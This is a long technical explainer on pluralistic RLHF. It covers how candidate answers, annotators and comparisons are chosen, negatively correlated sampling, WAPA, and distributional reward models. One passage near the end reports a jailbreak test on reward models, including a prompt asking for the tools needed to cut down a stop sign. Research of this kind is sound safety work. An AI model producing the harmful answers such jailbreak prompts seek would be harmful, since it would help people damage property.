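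Discarding noise is still worthwhile, but treating consistent dissent as a fault is a mistake. An annotator who clicks at random would have a steepness near zero, so a strongly negative steepness indicates consistent dissent. Such an annotator may be a saboteur, but may also belong to a group that needs its own reward function.

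## Which answers should people be asked to compare?

A separate reward function can help dissenters only if the data include answers they would choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Meta, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the candidate set (the answers an annotator sees) contains only secular replies, the annotator's choice can't show which kind they prefer.

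The same thing is visible in the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose an answer's reward is its general quality q plus a weight w times its religious content s. The reward gap between answers A and B is then

q(A) − q(B) + w · ( s(A) − s(B) ).

If neither answer has any religious content, the last term is zero and every value of w fits the choice equally well, so hiring more annotators, or more religious ones, doesn't help estimate w.

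Developers usually generate candidates by temperature sampling, in which a model writes each answer independently, choosing tokens with some randomness. If 4% of a model's replies are religious, the probability that a set of four contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%. The other 85% of sets contain no information about w.

### How similar are models' answers?

The Meta researchers measured this using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which centre on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as gender equality, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

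The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). The study used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help with stage fright. Each person saw 20 of them, with four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. For 70% of the prompts, the value dimension was one of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along the relevant dimension and averaged each person's scores.

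All five countries had people with every combination of values, and the countries looked much alike. The 21 models, which included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama from early 2025 or before, were far more uniform. Nearly all of them leaned secular-rational and self-expressive when they answered in English. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell in the models' range (at or above the lowest model's score on both dimensions). The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. The paper also cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that different models often gave very similar answers to 26,000 real open-ended prompts.

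The 41% figure probably understates the models' popularity because it leaves out every time someone chose Llama's default answer. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave people two options at that end. But Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. They may have liked its values or just its style.

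The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. An American who saw 20 prompts would have about 14 on these dimensions, but only five or six after the exclusion, which is fewer than three per dimension. Someone choosing at random could easily get an extreme average from three choices, so some of the apparent variety among people must be noise. It is unlikely to be all noise, since most disagreement between annotators elsewhere isn't. But the survey exaggerates the contrast with the models, whose scores average over many more prompts. When the researchers put the default choices back in, people's scores moved towards self-expression but stayed evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational.

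This problem doesn't affect the evidence about candidate sets, because that evidence concerns only the models. Averaged across models, 15% of temperature-sampled sets of four answers included a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

### Asking for four different answers at once

The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which means generating a set of candidate answers so that including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely. Their version needs only a prompt. The developer sends the model one request, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," instead of asking the same question four times. The model writes the answers one after another, with a marker before each. Because a language model bases every new token on the text so far, it can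 avoid repeating earlier answers. The developer then splits the text at the markers and shows the four answers to an annotator.

One test prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" With temperature sampling, GPT-4o began all four replies with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With negatively correlated sampling, one reply suggested working on the task for just five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity and that a conversation has value in itself.

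This method raised the share of candidate sets with an answer expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values from 30% to 53%, although neither appears in the instruction. Some of the increase may come from the model writing such answers more often rather than spreading them more evenly across sets. If 20% of a model's answers were traditional, 59% of independently sampled sets would include one, and this would rise to 80% if no set contained two. Either change helps with learning preferences, but 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer.

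### Do models learn more from varied answers?

To find out, the researchers used opening prompts from PRISM to make three training sets with different candidate answers. The first had temperature-sampled answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated answers from Llama-3.3-70B. PRISM's 21 models date from 2023 and are not the 21 models in the survey.

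No people took part in this test. A judge model, GPT-4o, picked the answer in each set that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained models on these choices, and the same judge then compared their answers to new prompts with those of the untrained model. These are the win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

| Target value | One model, temperature sampling | 21 models, temperature sampling | One model, negatively correlated |
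|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama, supervised fine-tuning alone, a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, and putting ten example choices in the prompt. Fine-tuning generally raised win rates from near chance to about 70–90%, though some gains were much smaller. With GRPO, the larger model reached only 55% for secular-rational values. Using negatively correlated answers from one model worked better than using answers from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values.

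The comparison with 21 models isn't entirely fair, because PRISM's models were older and had instructions to keep their answers to 50 words, which leaves less room to express values. The researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same instructions when testing on this data, but that can't make up for what the training answers lacked. The comparison between the two Llama datasets is fairer and shows gains of a similar size.

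Using one judge for both labelling and testing is less of a flaw than it sounds, because the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's standard from a given set of answers. That standard needn't be perfect. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was right 86% of the time for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. The experiment does leave out disagreement between annotators, since every label in a training run was based on the same value. Real annotators would favour different values, and a single reward fitted to their choices would still average them. Better candidate sets give a developer the information needed to serve a minority, but the developer still needs a training method that uses it.

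### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM remains useful because it links each participant to their conversations and ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants held 8,011 conversations on topics of their choice and were encouraged to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then wrote both answers in every later turn. These answers were more alike and received closer scores, so the comparisons become less informative as a conversation goes on.

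Community Alignment is the dataset that the Meta team collected in 2025 using negatively correlated sampling. It is much larger than PRISM and has more data from each person, but covers fewer countries:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500, from 75 countries | 3,603, in five countries |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
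| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Source of the first answers | Up to four different models | Three negatively correlated answers and one default, all from Llama-3.3-70B |
| What people recorded | A rating of each answer | The best answer, with reasons for 44% of comparisons |

With ten annotators on the same prompt, researchers can measure disagreement directly, which they can't do with PRISM. PRISM's ratings give more information about strength of preference, though people use rating scales differently. Community Alignment also has gaps. Annotators in every country had to know some English because the task instructions were in English. The prewritten prompts leave out politics, health and human rights, where differences in values might matter most, although annotators also wrote their own prompts.

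Choices among three or more answers can also reveal how people's tastes for different answers are correlated, which Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove is impossible with pairwise choices in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. In the earlier example of two populations in which every pair of answers splits 50–50, asking people to choose from all three answers at once would tell the populations apart, because people in the first would never choose B and people in the second would choose it half the time.

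### Choosing pairs to learn a single reward

Most methods for choosing comparisons aim instead to learn one reward from as few labels as possible. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) assumes that all choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with one true reward, and looks for the pairs that best help a policy maximise it. Because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward gaps, even a big mistake about such a gap hardly changes the predicted choice, and training is slow to correct it. PILAF compensates by showing pairs with large gaps more often.

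To do this, it builds an optimistic and a pessimistic variant of the current policy π:

optimistic: proportional to π(y) · exp( r(y) )

pessimistic: proportional to π(y) · exp( −r(y) ),

where r is the reward that DPO reads off the policy. In the theoretical version, at least half of the pairs contain one answer from each variant, and the rest contain two answers from the current policy. Adding up the probabilities shows that, compared with ordinary sampling, a pair with estimated gap d gets a weight proportional to

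2 + exp(d) + exp(−d),

which is exactly one divided by the slope of the logistic curve. The weight is 4 for a gap of 0 and 9.5 for a gap of 2. Feng and colleagues prove that, with this weighting, a training step that improves the fit to people's choices also moves the policy, to a close approximation, in the direction that most increases the true reward minus the KL penalty. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, in which another reward model stood in for annotators, PILAF cut labelling and computing costs by more than 40% when training alternated between collecting data and running DPO.

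PILAF won't bring back an answer that the policy has stopped producing. In the earlier 70–30 example, training with β = 0.1 left B with a probability of about 0.02%. PILAF's pessimistic variant would raise this only to about 0.05%, so annotators would still almost never see B.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) starts with a more varied set of answers, using 30 open models to respond to every prompt. A group of small reward models scores the answers, and the spread of their scores measures uncertainty. The method then uses a selection rule to pick two answers to compare. One rule, DRTS, draws two random sets of scores consistent with the estimates and takes the highest-scoring answer from one and the lowest-scoring answer from the other. Another, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one answer would be most likely to beat the other if the scores were as favourable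 to it as is plausible. Both rules therefore favour pairs with a large difference in quality. A language model judges the two answers on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following.

On four standard benchmarks, models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. However, the method tends to skip the comparisons that matter most to pluralistic alignment. Two well-written answers with opposing values would both score highly, so their predicted gap would be small. If people split evenly between them, the correct gap is zero, however strongly people feel. Negatively correlated sampling is designed to produce such pairs.

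Melikidze and colleagues find that variety matters for reward models. On the RewardBench 2 test, random pairs raised the starting model's score by 28 points, close to the 31 points for DRTS and 34 for DeltaUCB. Always comparing the answers of one small and one large model from the same family raised it by only 10, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. But they still measure accuracy by a shared standard, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise assumes a single Bradley-Terry reward. None of these methods is designed to find out where people disagree.

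### Whose idea of diversity?

When a developer asks a model for replies that reflect diverse values, some of the replies may be stereotypes. A stereotyped reply could do more harm than leaving the view out. Suppose the only religious reply to the bereaved user is a preachy caricature. Religious annotators may pick a well-written secular reply instead, and the reward model would then learn that they dislike religious content, whereas it would have learned nothing about this if the set had contained no religious reply.

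Models have trouble reproducing the variety among real people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to several models, and had GPT-4o play each of them in a copy of the experiment. The simulated users were far more alike than the real ones and discussed different topics from them. This evidence is indirect, because imitating a person is a different task from writing an answer that the person would like.

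As a precaution, the Meta team's prompt for the released dataset instructed the model to avoid openings such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective". This removes the labels, but an answer can be a caricature without one. Before the main survey, the team also ran a pilot with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe a better answer when none of the options suited them, and they wrote their own ideal replies to four prompts. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions stood out in what they wrote, which helped the team decide which values the survey would cover, but a model still wrote the answers that expressed those values. The researchers acknowledge that they tested negatively correlated sampling on only these two dimensions, so their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence against temperature sampling.

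Another option is to use answers that people wrote. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its sets of options from Reddit comments. It repeatedly picks a comment that is relevant to the request but unlike those already picked, mixes popular and unpopular comments, and rejects any too similar in meaning. This also makes the candidates negatively correlated, without relying on a model to simulate other people's views. Reddit users aren't typical of the public, and they have written nothing about many of the things people ask chatbots. But even a modest number of human-written answers would let a developer check for caricature, by testing whether religious annotators choose a religious person's reply more often than a model's imitation of one.

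### Does correlation undermine RLHF?

A more theoretical objection to negatively correlated sampling is that it deliberately makes the answers in a pair dependent on each other. Gölz and colleagues proved that without independence, RLHF's distortion (its worst-case loss of average utility) has no upper limit.

Independence matters because it gives every answer the same mix of opponents, which makes their win rates comparable. Suppose instead that every pair contains one traditional and one secular answer, and that 30% of annotators always choose the traditional one. A thoughtful traditional answer and a clumsy one would each win 30% of their comparisons, so both would get the same reward. If these two were sometimes compared with each other, all the traditional annotators would choose the thoughtful one. Even if the other annotators were indifferent, it would win 65% of the time, and the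 reward model would learn the difference. A dataset with too much contrast can therefore show that a minority exists but not which answers serve it well.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because asking for four diverse answers is unlikely to produce the long chain of ever-worse answers used in the proof. However, nobody appears to have calculated how much distortion asking for diverse answers does cause.

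Developers could also change the training method. The guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback doesn't need independent answers, but it does need enough data on the rarest pairs, so it requires a very large number of comparisons if similar answers are almost never paired. Brodkey and colleagues' proof for GLHF also covers a form of dependent sampling, in which one answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other is drawn at random from the remaining answers. With 100 possible answers, their bound on the number of comparisons needed is 50 times smaller for this method than for random pairs. However, their algorithm requires a fixed list of answers and known probabilities for each pair, which a developer doesn't have when prompting a language model for four diverse answers.

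The guarantees for independent sampling assume so many comparisons that even rare answers eventually appear, but real annotators see only a few answers to each prompt. If those answers never include what a minority wants, the guarantees do not help that minority. A sensible compromise would be to keep the varied candidate sets and add some pairs of answers that express similar values, so that annotators can also show which of two traditional answers, or two secular ones, they think is better.

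## Whose judgements should be collected when the budget is limited?

Varied answers help a minority only if some of the people comparing them belong to it. The simplest plan is to recruit annotators at random. A random panel of 40, about the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, has a 1.5% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 10% of the population, and a 45% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 2%. A truly random panel is also hard to recruit, because it requires a list of the whole population and the people drawn from it must agree to take part.

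Quota recruitment sets the number of people from each group in advance, say four of the 40 from the 10% group. This guarantees the group is present, but the places are filled by volunteers, who may differ from the rest of their group. For example, a quota for age or religion wouldn't have corrected for Community Alignment's English requirement.

A developer can also oversample a small group, so that it makes up a larger share of participants than of the population, and can reweight the comparisons afterwards.

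### How oversampling changes the fitted reward

Suppose a developer buys 1,000 comparisons between answers A and B, each from a different person. A 10% minority chooses A 20% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 60% of the time.

| | Comparisons from the minority | Share choosing A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the population | 100 | 56% | 0.24 |
| Minority oversampled | 500 | 40% | −0.41 |
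| Oversampled, then reweighted | 500 | 56% | 0.24 |

Oversampling alone reverses the sign of the reward gap, because it gives the two groups equal weight even though one is nine times as large. Reweighting multiplies each comparison's loss by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. Here, weights of 0.2 for the minority and 1.8 for the majority restore the original gap.

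Recruiting extra members of the minority still reduces the standard error of the minority's 20% from 4.0 points to 1.8, though it raises that of the population's 56% from 1.5 to 2.0. But if the developer fits a single reward, the added precision does little for the minority's members, because their weight is back at 10%. It matters more if the developer fits a separate reward for each group.

Reweighting can't help a group with no annotators, and it is risky for a group with very few. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only one person in a panel of 40, that person gets a weight of four, and their personal views are treated as the group's. No set of weights is neutral. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues argue that the developer must first decide what to estimate, such as the average utility, a subgroup's utility or an individual's.

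### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

Active selection chooses each comparison based on the answers so far. A common rule is to ask about the pair whose predicted outcome has the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to 50–50. Some methods also choose who should answer.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make both choices at once. They assume that everyone shares one reward, a weighted sum of known features, and that annotators differ only in steepness b, which can vary by subject. Write z for the difference between two answers' features and g for their estimated reward gap. One annotator's answer then adds

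b² · σ(bg) · σ(−bg) · zzᵀ

to an information matrix H, which records how precisely the data pin down the weights. A D-optimal design makes the determinant of H as large as possible, and so makes the region in which the true weights plausibly lie as small as possible. One more answer multiplies the determinant by

1 + b² · σ(bg) · σ(−bg) · zᵀH⁻¹z.

The last factor, zᵀH⁻¹z, is large when the data collected so far provide little information about that combination of features. At each step the algorithm calculates this multiplier for every available pair and annotator, collects the judgement with the largest multiplier, and refits the reward.

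The most reliable annotator isn't always the best one to ask. These are the values of b² · σ(bg) · σ(−bg) for two annotators:

| Estimated reward gap | Steepness 1 | Steepness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

On the close pair, the careful annotator's answer is almost six times as informative as the noisier annotator's. On the other pair, the noisier annotator's answer is nearly five times as informative, because the careful annotator will almost certainly pick the better response, which reveals little about the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough answers, actively choosing pairs and annotators together gives a determinant at least as large as actively choosing only the pairs or only the annotators.

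An earlier paper, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), chose only the annotator and drew the pairs at random. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) also consider when to ask at all, since each query has a cost. In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can consult professors about which kinds of paper are relevant. The best conference depends on whether applied papers are worth 8 or 6 to the student, when benchmark papers are worth 5. A near-perfect judge prefers applied papers either way, so their answers can't show which value is right. The answers of a less accurate judge, with a steepness of 0.5, can help because this judge would prefer applied papers 82% of the time if they are worth 8 and 62% if they are worth 6.

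However, only moderate noise helps. The noisy professor in the paper's example has a steepness of 0.01, which gives probabilities of 50.75% and 50.25%. Telling those apart would take tens of thousands of answers. In simulations, the system earned more when it could choose which professor to ask than when it got one at random.

### Missing data or lasting disagreement?

A prediction of 50–50 can mean that the reward model has too little data, or that it has plenty and people are evenly split. An entropy rule can't distinguish these cases, so it may keep collecting judgements on a question where the even split is already known.

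Expected information gain is a better rule. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, calculate it by sampling many reward models that fit the data so far. The gain from asking about a pair is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose half the sampled models give A a 95% chance of winning and half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.71 bits. If thousands of people have already split evenly, every model predicts 50%, so both entropies are 1 bit and the gain is zero. D-optimal design also gives such a comparison a low score, because zᵀH⁻¹z shrinks as answers to similar comparisons accumulate.

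But the information gain is zero only for a model with one reward for everybody. If the reward model took the annotator's group as an input, the same pair might be among the most useful to ask about, because the developer still doesn't know who is on which side. So an entropy rule can collect too many judgements on a known disagreement, while information gain with a single reward stops the collection before anyone has learned what divides people.

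Choosing annotators by steepness has a related problem, because the developer can mistake unusual tastes for carelessness. If the developer estimates someone's steepness at 0.2, the maximum value of their answer is 1/25 of the maximum for someone with a steepness of 1, and the algorithm will rarely select them again. Freedman and colleagues say that their method is for people who share the same values, and they leave combining different values to social choice theory.

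### Does active selection beat random choice?

Active selection may not beat random selection even when a single standard decides every comparison. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on four open models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO on new answers generated by the current policy. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gaps. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels. The active method did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

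Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness comparisons. Random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by an average of 10 to 12 points, mostly because some runs collapsed, while active selection left them almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method. The extra computing time would also matter less to a developer who pays people for every label.

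ActiveUltraFeedback's selected pairs did beat random ones, perhaps because the answers came from 30 models. Oh and colleagues chose among one policy's answers, which probably differed less, so there was less to gain from choosing carefully.

The case for active selection is weaker still when annotators really disagree. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on simulated robot-control tasks. When a computer generated the labels from one known reward, three of the five learned significantly faster with pairs chosen by information gain than with random pairs. When a crowd of human annotators provided the labels, none of the five did better than with random pairs. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things, but they didn't test this, and carelessness could have had the same effect. *The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024), an early student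 experiment, reversed a growing share of simulated labels. On a spacecraft-landing task, active selection did better than random selection when no labels conflicted and worse when many did.

None of these studies measured which people gained or lost from the choice of comparisons.

### Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes that distribution the goal of data collection. Its method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), starts with an AI-simulated annotator, a language model that reads a description of a person and predicts which answer that person would choose. The developer can afford to replace only some of these predictions with people's actual choices.

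WAPA first measures how well the labels represent each person. If the AI gives a 90% chance to the answer the person would pick, the error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the person would pick the other answer, the error is 0.81. A comparison the person has answered has no error. Person i's utility is

Uᵢ = 1 − the average error over all of person i's comparisons.

The developer then combines these utilities into one measure of welfare:

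welfare = sum over people of wᵢ · (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ.

The weight wᵢ lets the developer favour a chosen group, and ε is a small positive constant. When ρ is 1, a gain in accuracy counts equally for everyone with the same weight. Lower values of ρ favour people whose labels are less accurate. (At ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power.)

Nobody knows the AI's errors before people answer, so WAPA estimates them by consulting three other models. If the simulator gives A a chance of p and the others' average is m, the estimated error is

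s = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p² = (p − m)² + m(1 − m).

It is large when the simulator disagrees with the other models, or when those models put the choice near 50–50. With M comparisons per person, asking about one of them raises welfare by approximately

(s/M) · wᵢ · (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1).

Suppose ρ is −5, ε is 0.5 and everyone has the same wᵢ. A person with a utility of 0.7 then has (1.4/1.2)⁶ ≈ 2.5 times the weight of a person with a utility of 0.9. Each has ten comparisons, and the largest estimated error is 0.4 for the first person and 0.7 for the second. The first person answers first, because 0.4 × 2.5 is 1.0, which is more than 0.7. With ρ = 1, the second person would have answered first. The first person's answer raises their utility to 0.74 and lowers their relative weight to about 2.1. If their next-largest error is 0.3, its weighted value is about 0.62, which is less than 0.7, so the second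 person answers next.

Repeating this step until the money runs out gives the highest estimated welfare that any selection of the same size could achieve. Greedy rules often lack this guarantee, but it holds here because an answer from one person doesn't change anyone else's utility, and each further answer from the same person adds less than the one before. The gains shrink because WAPA takes each person's largest errors first and the person's weight falls as their utility rises. The largest remaining gain is therefore always at the front of somebody's list, so taking it each time collects the largest gains overall. The guarantee covers only estimated welfare, so the selection may still be poor if the other models misjudge the errors.

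### What WAPA achieved

Ding and colleagues tested the choice of labels on synthetic personas, whose preferences a language model had written, and on real answers to American opinion surveys. These are the average utilities, multiplied by 100, when the developer buys 20% of the labels and uses equal weights and ρ = 1:

| | 77 synthetic personas: everyone | Lowest tenth | 895 survey respondents: everyone | Lowest tenth |
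|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 42.7 | 23.9 |
| Random choice | 85.5 | 81.8 | 54.3 | 35.8 |
| Highest entropy | 86.8 | 81.8 | 53.4 | 34.7 |
| WAPA | 90.4 | 87.5 | 58.4 | 39.8 |
| Choice by someone who knows every error | 96.8 | 94.6 | 62.7 | 44.2 |

WAPA did clearly better than random choice for both populations, while entropy did slightly worse than random for the real respondents. The survey columns also show that the simulator, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, predicted real people badly. The questions had three to five options, and giving every option the same probability would score at least 60, which is higher than WAPA's score after collecting a fifth of the answers. This suggests that the simulator was confidently wrong about real people much of the time. Equal probabilities would still be useless as training labels, because they contain no information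 about what anyone wants.

The training tests used only synthetic personas, and both the "human" labels and the "true" labels were the language model's account of what each persona would prefer. Ding and colleagues trained the same small model with DPO on a mixture of purchased and AI-predicted labels, showing it each persona's description so it could learn different preferences for different people. They set ρ to −5 and gave double weight to a target group, a random tenth of the personas. Buying 20% of the labels with WAPA recovered 75–86% of the difference in average utility between training on AI predictions alone and training on all the true labels. BAL-PM, a competing active method, recovered 50–59%, and entropy recovered 40–49%.

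The percentages also make the benefit look larger than it was. WAPA's lead over BAL-PM was only 0.3 to 0.5 points of utility, which suggests that the whole gap between AI and true labels was a point or two. In a small test, 13 people ranked the trained models' replies by how well they suited an invented persona, rather than by their own preferences. They ranked WAPA's replies above those from random and entropy selection, and about level with those from training on all the true labels.

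### Who sets the priorities?

In WAPA, the developer chooses the target group, its weight and the value of ρ. Ding and colleagues give the example of an educational assistant that puts more weight on students who like to be guided by questions than on those who want brief answers. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of the random tenth gave its members more than a third of the purchased labels and raised their utility by 9 to 10 points, but lowered both the average and the utility of the people with the least accurate labels.

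Changing ρ from 1 to −5 with equal weights had a much smaller effect, raising the lowest tenth's utility by at most 0.3 points, because the personas' utilities were close together. A persona at 0.77 gets only about 1.3 times the weight of one at 0.82. After training, the effects of all these choices nearly disappeared. On the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, no measure of utility for the training personas changed by more than 0.13 points. Picking informative comparisons mattered more than deciding whom to favour, at least for these personas.

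The priorities can't be derived from the mathematics alone. Ding and colleagues prove that if separate groups each need a minimum average utility, and the budget can meet all the minimums together, then some set of weights allows a selection that meets them. But the right weights depend on the AI's true errors, which the developer doesn't know in advance, and somebody has to name the groups and set the minimums. If ρ is negative enough, the weights stop mattering and the budget goes towards raising whoever has the lowest utility, which is the same max-min aim that some methods apply to rewards. The people affected take part in these decisions only if the developer includes them.

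### When the AI is most wrong about the people it knows least

WAPA's estimates depend on the simulator and the other models making different mistakes. Suppose they all share a stereotype and give A a 95% chance of being chosen, but the person would choose A only 30% of the time. WAPA would estimate the error as 0.05 when it is really 0.63. If all this person's comparisons are like that, WAPA puts their utility at 0.95 instead of 0.37, and with ρ = −5 it gives them about 1/22 of the weight they should have. Together, the two mistakes make a question to this person look nearly 300 times less valuable than it is, so WAPA would pass over the worst represented people even though it is meant to favour them.

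Shared mistakes of this kind are plausible, since different models tend to express similar values and GPT-4o made PRISM participants too similar to one another when it imitated them. The risk is greatest for groups that appear rarely in the models' training text. Ding and colleagues offer an optional step that uses purchased labels to correct predictions for similar people, which improved results for the lowest tenth. But this step can correct a stereotype only if some purchased labels contradict it.

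Random selection is useful here because it doesn't rely on the models' estimates of their own accuracy. A developer could set aside part of the budget for random comparisons within each group and check the AI's predictions against the answers. A hundred answers per group would be enough to distinguish a group whose choices the AI predicts 85% of the time from one where it predicts 65%. For ten groups that is 1,000 labels, or about a tenth of the number WAPA used for the 77 personas in the table.

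## Can a reward model return a spread of scores?

Even with varied answers and well-chosen annotators, a reward model that gives each answer one score can't fit some simple disagreements. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them C, B, A, and everyone always votes according to their ranking. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the vote. A 60% win requires a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But if A is 0.41 above B and B is 0.41 above C, then A is 0.81 above C, and the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. The best fit predicts 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C.

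Those errors are small, but the scores also hide how people disagree. Some people put A first and others put it last, while everyone puts B second, yet the same scores would fit a population in which everyone leans slightly towards A. Some methods preserve the disagreement by returning a range of scores for each answer. Others train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do.

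### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed two versions of distributional preference learning. The mean-and-variance version returns a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and treats the answer's score as a draw from a bell curve. When someone chooses A over B, the loss is

− log Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The model can therefore explain a close vote by similar means or by wide spreads. If the means differ by 1, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

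The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Its loss is

− log [ P(A's score is higher) + ½ P(the scores are equal) ],

with the two scores drawn independently. Unlike a bell curve, this version can represent two camps, by putting half the probability near 0 and half near 1.

The paper first tested both distributional models on artificial data, where the answers were numbers between 0 and 1. An answer below 0.8 was worth its own value to everyone, while one above 0.8 was worth double its value to half the people and nothing to the rest. An ordinary reward model, which ranks answers by Borda count, would score 0.9 the same as 0.4, although 0.9 has more than twice the average utility. The distributional models gave wide spreads to the answers above 0.8, where people disagreed.

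To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the answers' means + average variance within an answer's spread).

If the answers' mean scores have a variance of 4 and the scores for a typical answer have a variance of 1, r² is 0.8. A lower r² means the text of an answer explains less of how people score it.

### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

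The main experiment used the same partly relabelled comparisons from Anthropic as the jailbreak test described earlier. Mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness labels lowered r² in both versions:

| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

So the models detected the conflict without being given any information about it. But no single value of r² shows that a dataset contains conflicting preferences. The categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same value the other version gave for the mixture. Careless labels also lower r², and GPT-3.5, which relabelled the data, agreed with the original annotators only 63% of the time when it applied the same standard they had used.

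Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the spreads to avoid harmful answers. They scored each answer by its 0.01-quantile, the level its score exceeds 99% of the time. For a bell curve this is m − 2.33s. One jailbreak prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful article had a higher mean than the refusal, but its spread was so much wider that its 0.01-quantile was lower.

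The table shows results for reward models trained on the mixed labels. The first column of figures covers the 187 jailbreak prompts, and the second shows how accurately each model predicts which answer to an ordinary prompt people found more helpful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
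| Mean and variance, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the low quantile, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one with average scores. With the low quantile, the categorical model made 25 mistakes, compared with 47 for the ordinary model. A reward model trained on harmlessness alone was even safer, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, no better than guessing. The researchers tested only how the reward models scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot with them.

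### Which answer is the contested one?

Comparisons often can't show how wide a spread should be or which answer it belongs to. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This rescaling affects any rule that subtracts the variance from the mean, but not r² or a ranking by low quantiles, because everything in them rescales together.

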